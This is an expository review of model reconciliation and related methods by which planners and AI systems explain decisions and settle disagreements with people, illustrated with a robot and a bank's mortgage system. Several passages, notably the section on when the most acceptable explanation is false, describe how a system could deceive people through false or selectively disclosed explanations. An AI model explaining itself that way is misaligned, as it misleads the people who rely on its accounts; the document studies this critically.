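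In *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling*, Seibert (2026) compared such drafts with 53 reference diagrams. Each task is to identify the classes, their attributes and the relations between them from a description in ordinary language, such as an account of how doctors order laboratory tests. The F1 score combines the share of a draft's elements that match the reference with the share of the reference that the draft covers. For example, a draft with ten classes, seven of which match classes in a nine-class reference, would score 0.74.

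On the larger set of 45 descriptions, the best language model scores were 0.75 for classes, 0.78 for attributes and 0.70 for relations. An older method based on grammatical rules scored between 0.35 and 0.45. On the other eight descriptions, whose reference diagrams were larger on average, the best language model scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.69.

These results probably understate what language models can do. Seibert tested only two, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, with their extended reasoning switched off. A draft also loses points for differing from the reference, although two good analysts might draw the same business differently. The scoring method agrees only moderately with human experts (a correlation of 0.42 for both classes and relations). Drafts at this level still need checking, because a missing relation can matter a great deal. In the laboratory example, doctors may not order tests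 for themselves but may order them for other doctors, so the same person can be both a doctor and a patient.

*Large language models for conceptual modeling* (Storey, Pastor and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel of researchers, including Maass, who were both optimistic and cautious about using language models in this work. For the bank, the quality of the draft would depend heavily on what it gave the language model to read. Given only column names, a language model could easily make "purchaser type" an attribute of the applicant, as the researchers did. With the CFPB's definitions, it would have the information to put the column in the right place. The officers and analysts would then have to read, debate and agree on the draft before it could serve as their shared account of lending.

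## How can a system work out what a particular person needs to be told?

A diagram on the wall gives every loan officer the same information, whatever each already knows. One officer may need a single fact about the mortgage system to understand a refusal, and a new colleague may need several. Researchers in automated planning have worked out a precise way to choose these facts. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) object that earlier planning systems mostly explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only their own model of the task. They propose a method called model reconciliation, in which the system compares its model with the person's and tells the person only the differences that make the plan look wrong.

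### Two models of one task

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. It uses a planning model, which engineers typically write by hand instead of fitting it to data. The model contains:

- facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at location 1", and a list of those that are true at the start;
- actions, each with preconditions that must hold before the robot can act, and effects that make facts true or false;
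- a cost for each action;
- a goal, which is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan cannot work. The optimal plan is the one with the lowest cost.

Model reconciliation needs two of these models. M_R is the robot's own model, and M_H is what the person believes the robot's model to be. In practice M_H is an estimate, so in Norman's terms it is a conceptualisation of a mental model and may be mistaken. The method splits both models into single statements, such as "moving requires a tucked arm". An edit adds one statement to M_H or removes one, and it must bring M_H closer to M_R. A set of edits *E* completely explains the robot's optimal plan π* if

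C(π*, M_H + *E*) = C*(M_H + *E*)

Here C(π*, M) is the cost of the robot's plan according to model M, and C* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. In other words, once the person has corrected the beliefs in *E*, they can't think of a plan with a lower cost than the robot's. Convincing them that the plan works isn't enough, because another mistaken belief could make a different plan look better.

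Every edit must agree with M_R, so the explanation contains only statements that are true of the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this restriction could use the same method to deceive people, by searching for false statements that make its plan look optimal.

### Three facts about the Fetch robot

Their main example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise and lower. It has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. The task is to carry a block from one location to another. The robot's plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. The person expects three, because they see no reason to tuck the arm. Their model lacks three facts:

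- **Arm rule:** moving requires a tucked arm.
- **Crouch rule:** moving requires a crouch.
- **Tuck effect:** tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

There are eight possible combinations of these facts. If every action costs 1, they have the following results:

| Facts the person learns | Cheapest plan, according to the person | Robot's plan, according to the person | Does this explain the plan? |
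|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Crouch rule | 4 | Fails | No |
| Tuck effect | 3 | 4 | No |
| Arm rule and crouch rule | 5 | Fails | No |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Crouch rule and tuck effect | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The arm rule alone is enough, but the explanation stops working if the person later learns the crouch rule, even though both rules are true. They don't know that tucking also makes the robot crouch, so they think it needs a separate crouch and expect the four-action plan to fail. If they know both the arm rule and the tuck effect, the explanation still works after they learn the crouch rule.

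### How much to tell

Chakraborti and colleagues define four kinds of explanation, which differ in how many of the differences they include:

- A **model patch explanation** gives every difference between the two models.
- A **plan patch explanation** gives every difference that concerns an action in the plan.
- A **minimally complete explanation** is the smallest set of edits that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.
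- A **minimally monotonic explanation** is the smallest set that makes the plan optimal and keeps it optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

For Fetch, the model patch and the plan patch both contain all three facts, since moving and tucking are in the plan. The minimally complete explanation is the arm rule. There are two minimally monotonic explanations: the tuck effect with either the arm rule or the crouch rule. A plan patch can also leave out something essential. It would not correct a belief that Fetch could throw the block to its destination, because throwing isn't in the plan.

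The 2017 paper gives the tuck effect and the crouch rule as its example explanation. This justifies the robot's plan, but the person still believes that the robot can drive with its arm stretched out. In their corrected model, a crouch could replace the tuck at the same cost. If they operated the robot themselves, they might make this change and tip it over, which is the accident the example is supposed to prevent. The other monotonic explanation, which pairs the tuck effect with the arm rule, is just as short and avoids this mistake. The arm rule alone also avoids it, because tucking the arm makes the robot crouch whether or not the person knows it.

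This happens because the definitions only cover whether the person accepts one particular plan, not what the person would do with the beliefs that remain uncorrected. A planner could choose between equally short explanations by checking whether the person's own best plans would work in the robot's model. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a study in which users valued some edits more than others that were equivalent in theory. Safety would be a good reason for such a preference.

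### Searching through possible beliefs

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single edits, then pairs, and so on, until the robot's plan is optimal in the edited model. After each edit, it has to solve a new planning problem to check whether the person could still find a better plan. The program saves time by first trying edits that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects.

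The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of facts that it can safely leave out. For Fetch, leaving out the tuck effect makes the plan appear to fail, so the search skips every larger set of omissions that includes it. The search can safely leave out either the arm rule or the crouch rule, but not both. The explanation therefore contains the tuck effect and one of the two rules.

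Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, deleting random preconditions and effects to create the human's model. In block-stacking and planetary rover problems, the models differed in ten ways, and minimally complete explanations needed only one to three of those differences. In delivery problems, where the models differed in five ways, the explanations still needed four or all five.

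The search can also be slow. For one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 seconds with five, and almost two hours with ten. A faster version replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks, but on two of the delivery problems it returned three facts when the person needed five. There is probably no fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* proves that finding minimal explanations is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists generally believe to be harder than NP. The problem is hard because the system has to find a set of facts and then rule out every better plan.

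### Do people explain plans this way?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a simulated search-and-rescue task in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*. A robot is inside a damaged building, and a human commander outside has an old map. Rubble has blocked some paths and new ones have opened, so the robot's best route may look bad or impossible on the commander's map.

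In one experiment, students took the role of the robot. For each of 12 routes, they saw the true map and their teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best one. The 12 students given only these instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps, which is a model patch. Another ten were also asked to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

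Chakraborti and colleagues wanted to know whether people would naturally explain a plan by reconciling models. Their experiment can't really show this, because they told people to correct a map until the route was optimal on it. Asking people to be brief then made the task, by definition, one of finding a minimally complete explanation. The results do show that people can find these explanations on small maps, and that they don't look for the shortest one unless they have a reason to.

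The notes that participants added unprompted may be more informative. Many of those who weren't asked to be brief wrote extra notes, and they were less sure that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. Others left out changes that the teammate could work out by watching the robot. For example, if it drives through a corridor that is blocked on the old map, the teammate can see that the rubble isn't there.

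In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on their old map, could ask for an explanation, and then judged whether the route was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then answered correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

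The scoring makes this result weaker evidence than it seems. Whenever people received a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the correct answer was "optimal", so someone who always gave that answer would have made no mistakes on those routes, even without reading the explanation. Better evidence comes from a few maps where the plan patch showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. Participants usually recognised this, so they could apparently tell what an explanation had left unproven. However, the study had no comparison group that judged the same routes without explanations.

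### When the person's beliefs are uncertain

The 2017 method assumes that the planner knows exactly what the person believes, and that the person's model is written in the same formal language as the robot's. The second assumption is a separate problem. The first is fairly reasonable in the rescue scenario, because the robot has a copy of the old map, but it is much less reasonable when the person has just bought a robot.

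*Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan et al., 2021) brings together the definitions and several extensions. One extension, described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), replaces the single human model with a set of possible ones. The planner assigns a probability to each statement it is unsure about, representing how likely the person is to believe it. An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works. An explanation that works in all of them is called conformant.

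Suppose there is a 30% chance that Fetch's user already knows the crouch rule and no chance that they know the other two facts. The arm rule alone has a robustness of 0.7, because it fails if the user knows the crouch rule. Adding the tuck effect raises the robustness to 1, but the user then has to learn two facts even if the arm rule alone would have been enough.

Asking the user a question can make the explanation shorter. If the user says they know about the crouch, the planner only needs to tell them the tuck effect; otherwise, it only needs to tell them the arm rule. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a conditional explanation. They acknowledge that it takes advantage of what the person doesn't know and could count as lying by omission. In the Fetch example, it also leaves some users thinking that a crouch is enough.

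Ten uncertain statements give 1,024 possible human models, but the planner doesn't have to check them all. It can construct the most permissive model, in which every uncertain statement makes the task easier, and the most restrictive one, in which every uncertain statement makes it harder. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one, it is optimal in all the models in between. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios (2024)* also covers people who are themselves more confident in some beliefs than in others.

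### Learning which facts help

A planner can also learn what to tell someone from other people's reactions, without a model of that person's beliefs. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) showed people a simulated warehouse robot that took a detour to an inspection station because it was carrying a fragile box. Participants received up to seven messages about the robot, one at a time, and marked which of its moves made sense to them. The researchers trained a decision tree on 38 people's answers to predict whether someone will understand a move after receiving certain messages. A planner can then use these predictions to look for the messages that make every move understandable and take the least effort to communicate.

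The decision tree predicted that one message, saying that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough to explain the detour. People could then work out that the box was fragile. The formal method would also have included that fact, because it doesn't account for people drawing conclusions from the robot's behaviour.

The tree scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests it on answers left out of training. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how many moves people understood anyway. The researchers had also taught everyone the same facts at the start, checked that they knew them, and then left out seven people who found nothing puzzling before the first message. Real users would differ far more in what they believe.

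The larger problem is that the tree learns which messages people accept, and Sreedharan and colleagues point out that nothing in the method requires those messages to be true. If a developer put a false but convincing message on the list, the program could select it, and the explanation would be plausible but not faithful. Developers can prevent this by allowing only messages they have checked against the robot's model.

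### People who cannot check the plan

Model reconciliation also assumes that people reason perfectly, so that anyone given the right facts will see that no better plan exists. A planner may need millions of steps to establish this, while most people have trouble keeping more than about three possibilities in mind. In the rescue experiment, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already optimal on their own map. The experiment's points system may have encouraged caution, but Chakraborti and colleagues also see these requests as a sign of how much effort it takes to check a route.

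Someone may have the right facts about the robot but be unable to work out what follows from them, and more facts won't help. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting the person name the alternative they had in mind. If the user asks why Fetch doesn't drive off immediately, the answer only has to compare that plan with the robot's. The planner can also break the problem into smaller parts, or show an example plan that includes the action the person expected and costs more. The person can check the example, but it doesn't prove that every such plan is worse.

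None of these techniques predicts how much effort a particular explanation will demand from a particular person. A short explanation may be easy to read but still leave the person with a long calculation. Sreedharan and colleagues say that researchers are still far from modelling human reasoning well enough to predict this effort.

### Inferring the mistake from a question

People reveal some of their beliefs when they ask for an explanation. Someone who asks a robot why it can't pick up the green cup probably thinks the robot can see the cup. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the mistaken belief behind such questions. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments.

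The language model picks out the object and the action in the question and compares them with the robot's own records. It looks for one of five explanations:

- the robot doesn't know this kind of object;
- it knows the object but doesn't currently detect one;
- it has never been trained to do the action;
- it can do the action, but a precondition is missing;
- the user is mistaken, and the robot can do it now.

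For example, if someone asks why the robot can't pour into a mug, the answer might be that the robot isn't holding a bottle. The program only looks for the belief that conflicts with the robot's records, so it doesn't need a full account of what the user believes. Those records can also be wrong, so the user can correct them.

Besch and colleagues tested the program on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It was right every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Many of the errors occurred because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy to 92%. A model given only the camera image and the question did considerably worse, so general knowledge about kitchens could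 not replace the robot's records.

The language model was a small one from 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the results don't show whether users understood the robot better, because no user study has been done yet. The same language model supplied half of the accuracy ratings, although its ratings closely matched those of the researcher who supplied the other half.

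A language model can also infer a belief that the person doesn't hold. *WSM-Aware HRI (2026)* therefore treats the language model's suggestions as hypotheses. The language model lists its assumptions and requests evidence, and the robot accepts a diagnosis only after checking it against its record of the surroundings. This check works well for questions like whether the cup is on the table, but less well for what the user believes about the cup, because the robot's sensors can't detect that.

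A system may correctly infer what a person believes and still not act on it. *BASIS (2026)* reports that language-model agents can identify a user's mistaken belief when asked about it, yet still carry out the user's instruction as if the belief were true. They did better when a single prompt told them to infer the belief and use it than when the two steps were separate.

Questions also reveal only the mistakes that lead people to ask them. A Fetch user who thinks crouching is enough has no reason to ask about it until the robot falls over. The system also can't assume an explanation has worked just because the person stops asking. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants (2025)* found that chat transcripts usually don't show how a user's mental model changed. Someone who ends a conversation may have got what they wanted or given up.

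### From planners to trained networks

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that model reconciliation doesn't depend on how the models are represented. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) applies it to sets of logical statements. If a conclusion follows from the system's statements but not from the person's, the program looks for the smallest set of the system's statements that, added to the person's, would make the conclusion follow. This version is faster than the earlier search when explanations are long or the models differ a lot, and it works on problems outside planning.

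A bank that used written rules to make mortgage decisions could use this directly. Suppose its system refuses anyone whose total debt repayments would exceed 40% of their income. An applicant earns $80,000 a year and would pay $30,000 on the mortgage and $6,000 on other debts, a total of 45% of income. The loan officer thinks that the limit is 50% and that only the mortgage counts, so the officer calculates 37.5% and expects an approval.

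The officer needs to be told both the correct limit and that other debts count. The limit alone would not explain the refusal, because 37.5% is still below 40%. Knowing only that other debts count wouldn't explain it either, because 45% is below 50%. A colleague who already includes other debts needs to be told only the limit. A list of feature attributions would be the same for both officers and wouldn't show what either of them had misunderstood.

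The bank's XGBoost system doesn't consist of statements like these. An officer who learned what one of its trees contains couldn't combine that with their own rules to predict a decision. The bank could describe the system in simpler statements, but some of them would be false for some applicants, so there would no longer be a guarantee that every edit is true.

A trained network also has no equivalent of an optimal plan. An optimal plan is the best way to reach a stated goal according to the planner's model, so someone who accepts the model and the goal has a reason to accept the plan. A trained network's output is just the value its function returns. Reconciliation could lead an officer to expect a refusal, but it wouldn't show that the refusal was sensible.

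Sreedharan and colleagues describe LIME as a special case of model reconciliation in which the person's model is empty and the explanation comes from a simplified local model. LIME fits the definition, but it lacks most of what makes model reconciliation useful. If the person's model is always empty, everyone gets the same explanation. LIME also lacks model reconciliation's guarantee that everything the person learns is true of the system.

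The learned version is easier to adapt. The bank could write a few dozen statements about its system, such as "for applicants like this one, a longer term makes approval more likely", and test each one by querying the system. It could then record which statements help which officers understand a refusal, and use those records to choose what to tell other officers with similar experience. It should judge success by whether officers can predict the system's decision on a similar application, not by whether they say they understand.

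## Which model should change when person and system disagree?

Model reconciliation always changes the person's beliefs, not the system's model. This is appropriate if the person has misunderstood the system, but a loan officer who objects to a refusal may have noticed a mistake.

Take the applicant whose repayments come to 45% of income, above the written limit of 40%, although the officer calculates 37.5% and expects an approval. Suppose the bank's records list a car loan as the applicant's only other debt. The officer may have left it out because they think that only the mortgage counts, or because they know the applicant has just paid it off. The figures are the same either way, but what needs correcting is different:

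| Situation | What should change |
|---|---|
| The officer wrongly thinks that only the mortgage counts | The officer's mental model |
| The applicant has paid off the car loan | The record that the system uses |
| A developer typed 40% although the bank's policy is 50% | The system's rule |
| The bank's diagram leaves it unclear whether "debts" includes car loans | The diagram |
| The officer's expectation is harmless and costs little to meet | The system's behaviour, even if its model is correct |
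| The officer understands the rule and thinks it is too strict | Perhaps nothing, but the bank should record the objection |

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, also want different procedures for different disagreements: inquiry when a fact is uncertain, deliberation when proposals compete, and perhaps negotiation when interests conflict. They warn that merging several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities won, which is a good reason to keep the last row of the table.

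Maass and colleagues leave the choice among these changes to "negotiation" but give no procedure for it. Other researchers have developed procedures, which differ mainly in which of the changes in the table they allow.

### Doing what the person expects

In explicable planning, a planner avoids a disagreement by choosing a plan that the person already finds sensible. In the rescue task, the robot could take the route that looks best on the commander's old map, even if a newly opened passage is shorter. The commander then needs no explanation, but the robot takes longer and the commander's map stays wrong.

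In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati let the planner combine the two approaches. It chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* that

minimise |*E*| + α × [C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)]

on condition that π is optimal in M_H + *E*, the person's corrected model. |*E*| is the number of facts the person has to learn, and the bracket is how much more the plan costs than the robot's cheapest one. The designer sets α, which converts extra cost into facts. Suppose the robot has three routes:

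| Route | Facts to explain | Extra cost | Total if α = 0.2 | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor | 0 | 4 | **0.8** | 4 | 12 |
| Partly new route | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | **2** | 4 |
| Cheapest route | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Each route is best for one value of α, but the formula doesn't determine which value the designer should choose. It also ignores who bears the extra burden, which falls on the whole team in the rescue task but could fall on applicants in lending. For example, if officers expect the system to refuse self-employed people, refusing them would save the bank a lot of explaining. A more defensible way to match officers' expectations would be to train the system so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. This may reduce accuracy only slightly.

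Another option is to let people test their own plan. In Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, someone might ask why a plan includes a certain action. The program adds a constraint that forbids the action, solves the new problem, and shows both plans side by side. The person can keep adding constraints until they are satisfied with an explanation or with one of the new plans, but they may also remain convinced that their own plan was better.

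This fits the way people ask about plans. When Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three planning scenarios, about 90% of the 168 questions people asked were about why the plan did one thing instead of another. The method assumes that the person and the planner agree on the goal, the available actions and most of the facts, so it works best for differences in preference. An officer who thinks the 40% limit is too strict could set it to 50% in a copy of the system and see which refusals would become approvals. The method wouldn't help with the car loan, because that dispute is about a fact.

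### Correcting the system through its explanation

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues let people change the system itself. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It used a naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate evidence from each word. For every message, it showed which words had counted towards each folder and by how much. People could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word more important, and the predictions changed accordingly.

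Some of the study's 77 participants used EluciDebug, and the others used a version without explanations in which they could only label messages. After half an hour, the EluciDebug group's classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group, although the EluciDebug group had labelled an average of 47 messages and the other group 182. Participants who used EluciDebug also scored 52% higher on a test of how the system worked.

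The control group had neither the explanations nor the word controls, so the study can't show which of the two helped. They probably helped in combination, because a list of words is much more useful to someone who can change it. The task also suited the method. Most people know that "goalie" belongs to hockey, and naive Bayes has a separate weight for each word, so the explanation could be both faithful and editable. The bank's XGBoost system has no such weights for an officer to adjust.

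Even if it did, officers' corrections would sometimes be wrong. An officer who removed purchaser type would improve the system, but one who increased the penalty for short loan terms because of two refusals last spring would probably make it worse. A bad correction in EluciDebug affects one person's folders, whereas one at the bank affects every applicant. The bank should therefore test officers' edits before adopting them.

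### Talking until the person understands

Dialogue can reveal why two sides disagree before either of them changes anything. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, extend model reconciliation to cases where the system doesn't know what the person believes. Each side has a set of logical statements, and an argument is a smallest consistent set of statements that proves a claim. There are four moves:

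- **Query:** the person asks for an argument for a claim.
- **Support:** the system gives one.
- **Refute:** either side gives a counterargument, which can use statements the other side has made.
- **Understand:** a side has nothing left to ask, support or refute.

The dialogue ends when the person makes the "understand" move. It has to end eventually, because both sets of statements are finite and nobody may repeat a move. Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning the person can then derive the system's decision.

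Success under this second guarantee means only that the person can reconstruct the system's decision, whether or not they agree with it, because the person's statements represent what they think the system knows. The method adds the system's arguments to the person's statements and deletes any of the person's statements that conflict with them. In the paper's worked example, the system doesn't answer the person's last objection. Both sides move to "understand", and the update then deletes the rule on which the objection was based. This gives the person an accurate picture of the system, but the system's own statements never change. An officer could point out that the applicant has paid off the car loan, and the dialogue could still end successfully, with the officer understanding a refusal based on an outdated record.

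Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on 97 people who had to find out why a household robot was offline. One group received a single explanation, and the other could choose from four questions to ask the robot. All of them then answered four multiple-choice questions:

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
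| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference is large enough to need checking. Each test question had four possible answers, so someone guessing at random would get one right on average. The single-explanation group did much worse, probably because their explanation left out most of what the test covered or pointed them towards wrong answers. The study shows that people learn more when they can get more of the relevant facts. Testing whether dialogue itself helps would require a third group that reads all the same facts in one text.

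### Arguments that can move either side

In *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, Rago, Li and Toni (2023) let the machine change its position too. Each side has a private graph in which arguments support or attack one another, and each argument has an initial weight between 0 and 1. The two sides take turns adding links from their own graphs to a shared one. When one side adds a new argument, the other learns it and decides how much weight to give it. The exchange is resolved when both sides take the same stance on the decision (for, against or neutral), and unresolved if they run out of things to add first.

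One of their formulas would work like this for the mortgage dispute. "Approve" starts at 0.5. "The applicant has a steady income" supports it with a strength of 0.4, and "the debts are too high" attacks it with a strength of 0.6. The attack is stronger by 0.2, so the value of "approve" falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the system is against approval. The officer then attacks that second argument by adding that the applicant has paid off the car loan. If the system gives this new argument a weight of *c*, the strength of "the debts are too high" falls to 0.6 × (1 − *c*). The system changes its position if this strength is below 0.4, which happens when *c* is greater than one third. A developer chose *c* beforehand, so the officer's chance of changing the decision depends on that choice.

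Rago and colleagues varied this number in simulations, with 1,000 exchanges per setting and a program in place of the person. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Weight the machine gives to new arguments | Exchanges resolved | Resolved exchanges in which the machine persuaded the "person" | The same, as a share of all exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 79.3% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 42.2% | 31.5% | 13% |
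| 1 | 55.5% | 20.4% | 11% |

As the weight increased, the machine persuaded the simulated person slightly less often, so the extra agreement came from the machine conceding. Whether that is good depends on who was right, which the simulation can't show because its arguments were random and its disputes had no correct answer.

The framework guarantees that every argument in the shared graph connects to the disputed decision, and that the final positions don't depend on who contributed which argument or in what order. With the formula above, if a resolved exchange ends with one side more favourable than it began, the graph contains at least one argument that could justify the change. An auditor could use this graph to check why the bank reversed a refusal. These guarantees assume that neither side contributes an argument it doesn't hold.

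### Ratify, refute, revise or reject

Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, describe a protocol with the same rules for people and machines. Every message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. After the opening message, the sender chooses the tag by comparing the other side's last message with its own view:

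- **Ratify:** the sender agrees with both the prediction and the explanation.
- **Refute:** the sender disagrees with one of them and keeps its own view.
- **Revise:** the sender disagreed but has changed its view.
- **Reject:** the sender disagrees with both.

An earlier paper, *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022), left open whether one side could refute a refutation. Baskar and colleagues allow this, so they limit how often the two sides may repeat the same step. With this limit, every session must end, provided both sides agree on whether two predictions or explanations match.

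In the car loan dispute, the officer disagrees with both the refusal and the reason for it, so a strict reading of the protocol would end the session immediately with a rejection. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by allowing rejections only after a minimum number of messages. The system opens with a refusal because debts would take 45% of income. The officer refutes this, predicting an approval at 37.5% because the applicant has paid off the car loan. The bank confirms the payoff with the car lender and corrects its record. The system then calculates 37.5% and revises its answer to an approval. The officer ratifies, then the system does, and the session ends after five messages. If the officer had instead not known that car loans count, the officer would have revised.

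The tags can't show whether a revision was justified. Suppose the officer demands an approval because the applicant is a friend, and the developers have built the system to defer to staff. The sequence would again be refute, revise, ratify, ratify. Baskar and colleagues call such a machine "compliant" and count the session as intelligible in both directions, because they define a session as intelligible for one side if that side ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects.

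Under this definition, intelligibility depends more on agreement than on understanding. Baskar and colleagues apply it to a study in which a radiologist judged a program's explanations of 30 chest X-rays. The radiologist ratified 17, refuted 11 and rejected two, and only the 17 count as intelligible. But in one refuted case, the radiologist wrote that the explanation had missed a cloudy area in the upper right lung that was consistent with Covid. A person has to understand an explanation fairly well to notice what is missing from it. Baskar and colleagues exclude such cases because a "refute" tag alone isn't enough to tell whether the person understood.

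Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, on diagnosing X-rays and planning how to synthesise drug molecules. In each setting, 17 to 19 of the 20 sessions were intelligible in both directions. A stricter standard requires one side to ratify or revise every time, and to revise at least once. The language model met it in 8 to 15 of the 20 sessions in each setting, and the human side never did. The chemists in the drug sessions could have revised, but the human side in the X-ray sessions was a fixed database that could not revise anything.

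As a safeguard, Baskar and colleagues' original protocol says that a side should revise only if it expects to perform better afterwards. In their controlled experiments, Mestha and colleagues enforced this by checking each revision against a set of validation cases. When they dropped the check in two further sets of sessions with chemists, the model could accept a person's explanation without performing any better. The bank would need repayment records for such a check, because comparing the system's decisions with lenders' past decisions would only measure how well it imitates the lenders.

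### When the most acceptable explanation is false

Most of these procedures count agreement or understanding as success, so developers may be tempted to optimise for it. Without model reconciliation's rule against false statements, a procedure can select a false explanation because it is shorter. An officer who thinks that the limit is 50% and that only the mortgage counts has to learn two facts before expecting the refusal. One false statement, that the limit is 35%, would also suffice, because the officer's own figure for the applicant is 37.5%. A program that minimises the number of statements would choose the false one. The officer would then accept the refusal, but would discourage debt-free applicants whose mortgages would take 38% of their income, although the bank would approve them.

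In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that a robot that models its teammate's beliefs could deceive the teammate in this way to help the team finish its task, even without malice or a badly specified goal.

Banning false statements doesn't remove the problem because, as Mirsky and colleagues note, selective disclosure can change people's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true. In Rago and colleagues' simulations, one strategy selects the argument expected to move the decision most, instead of the strongest one. At a weight of 0.5, this strategy raised the machine's share of successful persuasion from 31.5% to 41.5% of resolved exchanges. If a bank tuned its letters to reduce complaints, it could report whichever true reasons applicants were least likely to dispute. It might then leave out a debt that an applicant could show they had repaid.

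The bank can reduce this risk by testing whether people predict the next decision correctly. The false 35% limit would fail this test as soon as the officer judged an applicant at 38%. Selective letters are harder to detect, so applicants should also see every fact the system used.

### Who is able to change the system?

Rohlfing and colleagues argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* (2021) that an explainer and a listener build an explanation together. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and adjusts, and the listener's questions and reactions help determine what the explainer covers. Since 2021, TRR 318, a German research centre at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld, has worked on AI systems that explain themselves this way. It aims to include everyday users who differ in technical knowledge, education and social status.

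Schulz, in *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, doubts that this is possible with the usual idea of a mental model. In Norman's scheme, developers create both the conceptual model of the system and the account of what users believe, so Schulz concludes that developers ultimately decide on the users' models. This is a little unfair to Norman, who kept the researcher's account separate from what the user really believes. Schulz's point about control is stronger, because users can rate the explanations they receive but don't determine how the system behaves. The essay proposes that researchers give equal attention to what users, developers and algorithms each assume about the others. It reports no experiment, and equal attention from researchers would not give users more control.

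A refused applicant could have a long and responsive conversation with the bank's system and still be unable to change its records, its rule or its training. Better dialogue might strengthen the bank's position, because the system could tailor its answers to the applicant's doubts. The conversation is two-way only if some objections have consequences. For example, when an applicant disputes a debt, the bank could suspend the refusal until an employee has checked the debt.

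### Making the argument itself editable

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose that people and AI systems should work on the same argument. A language model drafts a graph of arguments and links each one to its source text, and a separate program calculates the conclusion from the graph. In a medical example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. When a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the program recalculates the conclusion, and the recommendation may change.

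The advantage of this design over feature attributions is that the graph faithfully explains the conclusion, because the program calculates the conclusion from the graph. The graph doesn't explain why the language model proposed these arguments and left out others. The paper is a proposal and reports no test with users. It leaves open who should start the dialogue, how to settle disagreements, when to stop, and whether correcting the arguments would take longer than working alone.

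*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this general kind for people who work with large document collections. The system divides arguments into claims, evidence, the assumptions that connect them, support for those assumptions, limits on the claims, and objections. The language model can suggest changes to a person's working graph, but suggestions take effect only when the person accepts them. If a later edit undermines one of the model's earlier results, the system marks that result as out of date.

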